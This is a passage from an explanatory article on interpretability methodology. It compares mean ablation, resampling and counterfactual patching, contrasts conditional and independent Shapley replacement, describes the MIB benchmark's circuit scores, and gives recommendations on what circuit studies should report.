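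Some replacements measure nothing that anyone wants to know, as with mean ablation's score for component 1, so it can be too generous to treat every replacement as the right one for some question. A replacement can also be wrong for a researcher's particular question. Someone who plans to delete everything outside a circuit shouldn't choose the circuit by resampling, because the X-Proportion circuit found that way would fail without its position information.

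Under both positions, a sufficiently precise question has a correct ablation. They differ on whether "how important is this component?" is precise enough, and the compiled model is some evidence that it isn't.

### Is mean ablation only a stand-in for resampling?

Another reader of the post asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The reply was that mean ablation doesn't take less compute, since both methods just insert a different value, and that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output.

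The reader had a more expensive kind of resampling in mind, one that averages the results over many draws. Let x stand for the activations inside the circuit, y for those outside it, and f for the output:

mean ablation = f(x, average of y)

one resample = f(x, y) for a single draw of y

full resampling = average of f(x, y) over all draws of y

The reader regarded a single resample and mean ablation as estimates of full resampling that take less compute. If f is linear in y, mean ablation gives exactly the same result as full resampling. Otherwise, mean ablation can have an error that using more prompts won't remove, while a single resample is noisy but right on average. For component 1, full resampling gives an output of 1, as in the intact model, but mean ablation gives 0.

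The bias towards a wrong output depends on how the researcher draws y. In the test on athletes, resampling gave 0% accuracy because the replacement athlete always played a different sport. If the researchers had drawn athletes regardless of sport, with the three sports equally common, a model that followed the replacement would have been right a third of the time, about the same as under mean ablation. The gap between 33% and 0% therefore comes more from the reference distribution than from averaging.

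Mean ablation is useful for pruning. Someone who prunes a network has to replace each deleted part with a fixed value, and if that value is the mean, the pruned network will output exactly f(x, average of y). However, mean ablation only approximates the typical effect of scrambling y.

The average also needs enough prompts. Miller and colleagues reproduced the IOI circuit's published score of 87% by averaging over only about four prompts, and larger samples gave higher scores. They point to an apparent oversight in the public code, which divides the requested number of prompts among the sentence templates. They hypothesize that a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, much as a single resample does.

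### Should the replacement fit what remains?

Work on input attribution raised a further question, which is whether the replacement for a missing feature should agree with the features that remain. Suppose a researcher keeps a set S of features from the input x and needs values for the rest. There are two common definitions of the model's output on S alone:

independent: average of f(x_S, x′_rest), with x′ drawn from all the data

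conditional: average of f(x_S, x′_rest), with x′ drawn only from data that match x on S

Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional average and the average that assumes independent features agree when the features are in fact independent, and otherwise lead to different Shapley values. KernelSHAP is defined with the conditional average but approximates it by assuming independence, because the conditional average is hard to compute.

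*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the approximation is in fact the right choice. In its example, two features are always equal, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model outputs the first, so f = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two Shapley values must sum to 0.5.

With conditional replacement, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output rises to 1 as soon as one of them is known. Each feature comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. With independent replacement, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

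Janzing and colleagues defend the independent result on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world. To measure one input's effect, a researcher should set that input directly and let the others vary as they usually do.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the opposite side. They object that independent replacement can give different explanations for models that behave identically on all real data. The two equal features show this, again for the input (1, 1):

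| Model | Independent: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Frye and colleagues showed that the choice of replacement matters by training a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data. Under independent replacement, its Shapley value for sex was zero. Under conditional replacement, the two networks had similar explanations. An auditor who used independent replacement might clear the second network, even though it treats nearly everyone as the first one did. Both results are accurate, because independent replacement measures how much the network uses the entry for sex, which is hardly at all, while conditional replacement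 also reflects how its predictions track sex.

Independent replacement also creates impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Keeping the first two features at 2 and 3 while drawing the third independently might give (2, 3, 7), which never appears in the training data.

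Frye and colleagues measured the harm on synthetic data where they knew the right explanation. In normal cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Independent replacement failed to rank them highest for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. It splices two cases together, which breaks the correlations between features, and the detector responds to broken correlations. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors, but they could sample from the true conditional distributions, which researchers seldom know for real data.

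Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and independent replacement a "catch-22". Conditional replacement requires a model of how the features are related, and its scores depend on which features the researcher lists. In the example with f = x₁, the first feature gets 0.5 if it is the only one listed, 0.25 if the second is listed too, and about 0.17 if another copy is added. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different scores. Independent replacement avoids this problem but depends on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. A dishonest designer can exploit that by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs.

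*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither option is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, in which the missing features change as they would in the world if someone set the remaining ones. In the example with f = x₁, the unused second feature would get 0.25 if it causes the first, and 0 if the first causes it. This option requires causal knowledge that researchers may not have.

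The same trade-off exists inside a network. If one head's output is resampled independently, it can be inconsistent with the outputs of the other heads. A replacement chosen to fit those outputs restores information the ablation was meant to remove. If a second head carries a copy of the signal, the fitted replacement will equal the original value, and the ablation will have no effect even if later layers use only the first head's output.

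Researchers often keep some features of the input fixed and vary the rest. Wang and colleagues average activations within sentence templates, which preserves the grammar, while a counterfactual prompt changes only one detail. Choosing what to keep is part of choosing the research question, which favours Miller and colleagues' position.

### What the MIB benchmark measures

*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes this choice explicit. It pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual because the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent". The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and ARC, a set of school science questions, and uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

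A method being tested ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and replaces the rest with activations from the partner input. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two scores:

CPR = area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better)

CMD = area between the curve and 1 (lower is better)

Suppose faithfulness is 0.7 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.3 over the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but CMD is 0.3.

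Mueller and colleagues ran one search method, edge attribution patching, with three replacement values. The table gives some of the CMD scores. The last row is from a separate test in which higher is better.

| Test | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
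| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.28 | not run | 0.74 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual patching beat mean ablation in all 11 combinations of model and task, but the test itself uses counterfactual replacements.

For the last row, they trained a model to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified, and measured how well each ranking separated the circuit's connections from the others. Mean and optimal ablation came out slightly ahead, which suggests that counterfactual patching's lead depends on the form of the test. But the row covers only one model, and the gap of 0.05 is smaller than the spread among three search methods that all used counterfactual values (0.71 to 0.81), so the result doesn't show that mean ablation finds more accurate circuits.

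The choice between CPR and CMD also affects which method wins. On MIB's public test data, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that its own method beats Matryoshka attribution on CMD but loses on CPR. It attributes most of Matryoshka's lead on CPR to overshoot, where circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community competition built on MIB, whose leaderboard remains open to new methods.

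### Ranking the same circuits under different ablations

Two studies from late 2026 held the circuits fixed and changed only the ablation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped parts in and out of published circuits for four tasks to make many variants of equal size. They scored each variant by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They also measured how well each variant's answers reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, always with resampling. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the variant with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

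| Task | Scored with resampling | Scored with means | Scored with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

With zeros on Greater-Than, the score ranked the worse variant higher in more than half of the pairs, and in those pairs that variant was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Resampling had low rates of such errors partly because the test on new prompts also used resampling. A test based on zeros might have favoured zeros. The firmer conclusion is that zeros and resampling can rank the same circuits very differently.

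Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. When they restored some of the model's normal activations, the preference reversed in 96 of 100 cases. They had selected these cases from persistent errors, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause the problem but not how often they do.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. For the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the answer was mostly no:

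| Ablation outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Researchers fit the optimal constants to match the model's output as closely as possible on average, yet the circuit reproduces the fewest of the model's mistakes with them. This makes it harder to argue that a single replacement is best. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on less than 1% of IOI prompts, so missing those prompts hardly affects the average. Resampling reproduces more of the mistakes but isn't clearly better, because the circuit also gets more prompts wrong that the full model gets right. Some of the mistakes it reproduces may also be due to noise, since there are only two names to choose from.

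Different replacements don't always lead to different explanations. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used several kinds of counterfactual input to search for the circuit that lets a protein model detect repeated sequences. It then tested each circuit with the counterfactuals used to find the others. The choice of counterfactual affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

### What a study should report

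If the ablation is part of the question, a score means little without a description of the ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define one. Besides the replacement value, token positions and direction, they are the size of the parts, whether the researcher replaces whole components or single connections, and whether the circuit or everything outside it is ablated. The original IOI test shows how little space the main details take:

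| Detail | Original IOI test |
|---|---|
| Replacement value | Mean |
| Reference distribution | Prompts with three unrelated names, around seven per template |
| Token positions | Each head kept only at the positions where the circuit uses it |
| Direction | Original prompt, with heads outside the circuit ablated |
| Metric | Circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's |

The reference distribution should suit the stage of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, because these show what each component tracks. They recommend a wide set of prompts for confirming a circuit, one that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles.

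The direction of patching matters because tests that seem equivalent let information through different routes. If a researcher restores a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run, the clean signal can still reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Replacing every connection outside the circuit during a clean run blocks those routes.

Papers need to give the formula for their metric as well as its name, because the same name can refer to different quantities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and defines faithfulness as a ratio that equals 1 for a perfect circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as a KL divergence, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Reporting results separately for right and wrong answers would also show where a circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes, which an average hides.

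A study also needs a null, a comparison that shows how a meaningless choice of parts would score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. That rules out chance, but because all 75 circuits passed, the test can't identify the best one.

A null is harder to beat when it matches the tested intervention more closely. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used prompts made of repeated symbols to select eight heads in Pythia-410M. They then zeroed those heads and measured how accurately the model identified which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Matching by layer rules out depth as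 the only reason the chosen heads mattered, but it doesn't match the size of the change, which Kousar and Zia's shuffled perturbations do.

Finally, a study should repeat its main result with a second ablation method. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, in which a hobbyist's one-head circuit disappeared under mean ablation, recommends this. Li and Subramani did so across all their models and tasks. Zero and mean ablation are a poor pair for this check in models whose average activations are close to zero, because the two replacement values are then nearly the same.

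Disagreement between ablations can be informative. If a part matters under zero ablation but not under resampling, it may supply something constant, like the position information in X-Proportion. Alternatively, zero may be a value that later layers never receive, as with component 1. Inserting the part's average at each position helps to tell these cases apart. If the average restores normal behaviour, the model needed only a typical value there. If it doesn't, the model may depend on variation that the average removes, or the average may be an unnatural value, as 5 is for component 1.
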